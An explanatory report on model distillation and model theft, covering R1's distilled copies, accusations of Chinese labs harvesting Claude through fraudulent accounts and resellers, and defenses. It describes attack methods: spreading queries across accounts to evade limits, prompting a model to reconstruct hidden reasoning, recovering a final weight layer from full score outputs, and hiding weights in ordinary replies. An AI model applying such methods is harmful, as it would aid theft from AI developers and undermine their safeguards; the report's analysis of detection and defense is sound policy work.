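Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps before answering, and a student trained on the steps practises the method too. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with smaller open models that it had trained on R1's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares them on a mathematics competition (AIME), a larger set of competition problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond):

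| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Copy based on Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Copy based on Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Copy based on Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Copy based on Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

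The largest copy got about nine tenths of the teacher's score on the competition and a little less on the science questions. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to produce such a copy, far fewer than the trillions used to train a large model from scratch.

How much computing power distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI found that it replaced several orders of magnitude of initial training on MATH, but only a several-fold amount on GPQA Diamond. Distilled models may also do worse outside popular tests, particularly where they have to recall facts. Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computing power needed several-fold, but less than tenfold. That is still a large saving for a company that already has a good model.

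Copiers don't always need a large dataset. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

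### The large campaigns

In February 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
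| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use and coordination |

DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a list of criteria so that the scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Claude's judgement could then shape the model being trained without that model ever seeing Claude's own solutions, so the grading doesn't look like copying.

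Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Much of the traffic in these campaigns came through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

A larger campaign followed. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to collect more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, 2026. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Google has described a smaller effort against Gemini, which Lawfare puts at 100,000 queries.

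The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency formally accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also said that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true value of the distilled data.

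China rejected the accusations the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Chinese officials had already defended distillation in private at talks in Chengdu in July, telling American officials that it was a standard technique. According to AsiaOne, they said they were open to acting against cases that amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. They are right that the technique is standard, and American laboratories routinely use it on their own models. But the American complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service, neither of which distillation requires.

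Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use, and that Beijing encourages it as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The government documents contain no instructions for companies to distil American models.

### How much of China's progress it explains

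The three agencies called distillation the core of the six companies' strategy. An American official told Reuters that the US government sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, gave the most detailed outside assessment of the February figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. That much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for a model the size of the one it was building.

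By the same assumption, though, those 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, not far short of the 4 billion that Epoch AI thinks is enough to distil R1. Both judgements can be right, because a few billion tokens can teach a smaller model to do competition mathematics but add little to a frontier model that already does it well.

Lambert later argued, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that distillation is becoming less important as laboratories do more reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a model learns mainly from its own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. Copied answers help most when a laboratory moves into a new field and needs a first set of good examples. He added that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand.

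He also thought that Claude Fable 5 had come out too late to influence Moonshot's Kimi K3, whereas the agencies said Moonshot had trained it on a significant amount of Fable 5 data. The agencies also list GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek drew on between late 2024 and mid-2025 for R1 and V3. But those three came out between July and September 2025, well after R1, so they could only have contributed to later updates. This is a reason to be cautious about which data ended up in which model, though it doesn't undermine the claim that the campaigns took place.

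Measuring cleanly how much distillation helps would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by a Washington think tank, notes that no outsider has the necessary data and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS argues that the companies' persistence shows distillation is worthwhile, since they would otherwise be making "a remarkable strategic error". Their persistence seems to be fair evidence that distillation is useful, but weak evidence of how useful, because queries are cheap compared with the chips these companies struggle to buy.

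Most of those who have published an opinion have a stake in the answer. Anthropic, for example, presents the campaigns as an argument for the chip export controls it has long supported.

### Hiding the reasoning and limiting the volume

Written reasoning is the most valuable thing to copy, so many American developers now hide it and show customers only the answer or a summary. Lambert thinks Google probably had copying in mind when it stopped showing Gemini's reasoning. He says answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on.

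But copiers can still get at hidden reasoning by having the model reconstruct it. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. A reconstruction may differ from what the model actually did, but it can be just as good for training, because the student model only needs a sound route to the answer. No provider seems to have published how much worse a student does with reconstructed reasoning than with the original.

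Honest users lose out too, because they can't check where a calculation went wrong and developers can't easily save the reasoning for later requests. Saving it made a big difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

Limits on volume also work poorly, because a copier can spread the exchanges across many accounts. At Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, 4 billion tokens take 160,000 to 400,000 exchanges. One account limited to 100 exchanges a day would need between four and eleven years, but the 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba case could do it with 16 exchanges each. A limit therefore helps only if the provider can tell that the accounts belong together. Otherwise, a limit strict enough to hinder copying would make the service useless to a programmer.

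### Finding the campaigns

Anthropic looks for accounts that share payment methods or timing, and for many similar prompts focused on one skill. Tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts look suspicious, even if a single prompt looks harmless. In some cases Anthropic traced the requests to particular researchers.

The resellers, known in China as transfer stations, exist to get around this. They replace the customer's identity with a purchased account and route the traffic through other countries. CNAS found one seller of Claude access with more than 50,000 transactions, and a reseller that lists banned accounts as an ordinary business expense. A campaign can also spread its requests over several cloud companies. Amazon, for example, promises customers that it won't share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer, so Anthropic may see little of what happens there.

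No provider has published a detection rate. Companies can describe only the campaigns they caught, and Anthropic counted millions of exchanges before it announced the campaigns it found. Detection probably raises the cost of copying and shortens the campaigns, but the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba case came after Anthropic described its detection tools in February.

Stricter identity checks are the natural next step, but they burden small customers. Anthropic has tightened verification in its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters most often set up accounts through them. The most effective restriction would be for a laboratory to offer its best models only to selected customers or inside its own products. Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory would stop offering general access for long, because so much of the business depends on it.

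The American government has mostly promised to help companies share information, a commitment it made in a White House memo in April. In the same week, a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish foreign companies that extract model capabilities. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that distilled abilities may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That may be true of the next model, but a copy that a laboratory has already trained keeps working after the laboratory loses its accounts, and other companies can distil from it.

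### Answers that train badly

A provider can also change what suspected copiers receive. It might give a correct result with reasoning that skips or garbles the important step, so a person could use the answer but a student model would learn a poor method. The three agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make its outputs less useful for training without harming legitimate customers, but it hasn't published results.

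Copiers can test for altered answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Checking is easy in mathematics and programming, because a program can verify the answer or run the code. A laboratory can also train a small model on a sample of new data and see whether the model improves. Altering answers is likely to be a better defense in writing, law or open-ended research, where quality is harder to score.

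The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* raises the objection that every false alarm gives an ordinary customer worse answers, and the customer has no way to know. Suppose, using mostly invented numbers, that a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers. If a detector catches 90 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other accounts, the service would degrade its answers for 22,500 distillers and almost 100,000 honest customers. If those customers use the model for medical or engineering work, closing their accounts openly would be safer than quietly misleading them.

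### What the exposed part saves a thief

A thief who holds part of a system needs to copy only the missing part. If only the last layer is missing, the thief can compute the activations H for any prompt, which leaves W as the only unknown in the equation Q = WH. Full lists of scores for d independent prompts then determine W exactly, without the leftover matrix G. For Llama2-70B, d is 8,192. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 attack of this kind, in which researchers extracted the private final layer of a model whose lower part was public.

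Split inference could make this even simpler, because the owner's server accepts activations instead of words. If the server holds only the last layer and returns all the scores, an attacker who sends a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else gets back one column of the weight matrix W. A server that returns only the chosen token reveals far less per query.

The same access might help an attacker copy several missing layers. The exact attacks on small networks fail on language models partly because they need very small changes to the input, which are possible with activations but not with words. Other obstacles remain, including attention, the number of weights and the limited precision of the outputs. Nobody seems to have tried this on a large model, and an owner could block it by masking the activations or by keeping the layers in an enclave that accepts inputs only from the layers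 before it.

The evidence is mixed on whether exposed layers help an attacker imitate the hosted part. They helped Zhang and colleagues' attacker a great deal but did not help the attackers in the SOLID experiments, probably because only Zhang and colleagues' attacker could fill in the missing part from a related public model.

The copies of R1 give a hint about language models, although nobody made them to test a split. All of them learned from R1's answers, but the copy built on the 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored two and a half times as high on AIME as the copy built on the smallest model. A copy learns more from the same answers when it starts from a better model, and a stolen frontier model would be a better start than any open one. If the missing part is the later training that taught the model to follow instructions or use tools, the thief is in roughly the same position as the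 Alpaca team, who had Meta's weights and bought 52,000 answers from OpenAI. Nobody seems to have measured how many queries a thief needs to reach a given score with and without the exposed part of a large language model.

A thief who needs fewer queries is also harder to catch. A campaign of 13 million exchanges has a pattern that a provider can find, but 50,000 exchanges over several months could pass for a small company's normal use. Splitting a model between layers makes detection harder still. CNAS notes that resellers can disguise everything about a request except the prompt, which must reach the model. If the customer's machine runs the first layers, the owner receives only activations and would have to infer the customer's question from them.

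An intruder who controls the server can also hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking replies. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, limit this by rerunning the model and checking that each token is one it would plausibly have chosen. For a one-terabyte model on a server that sends out a terabyte of traffic a day, they estimate that this increases the time needed for the theft from about a day to more than 200 days. Splitting the model weakens this protection, as it does RAND's limits on outgoing data, because if only 1 percent of the model is withheld, that part would leak in about two days.
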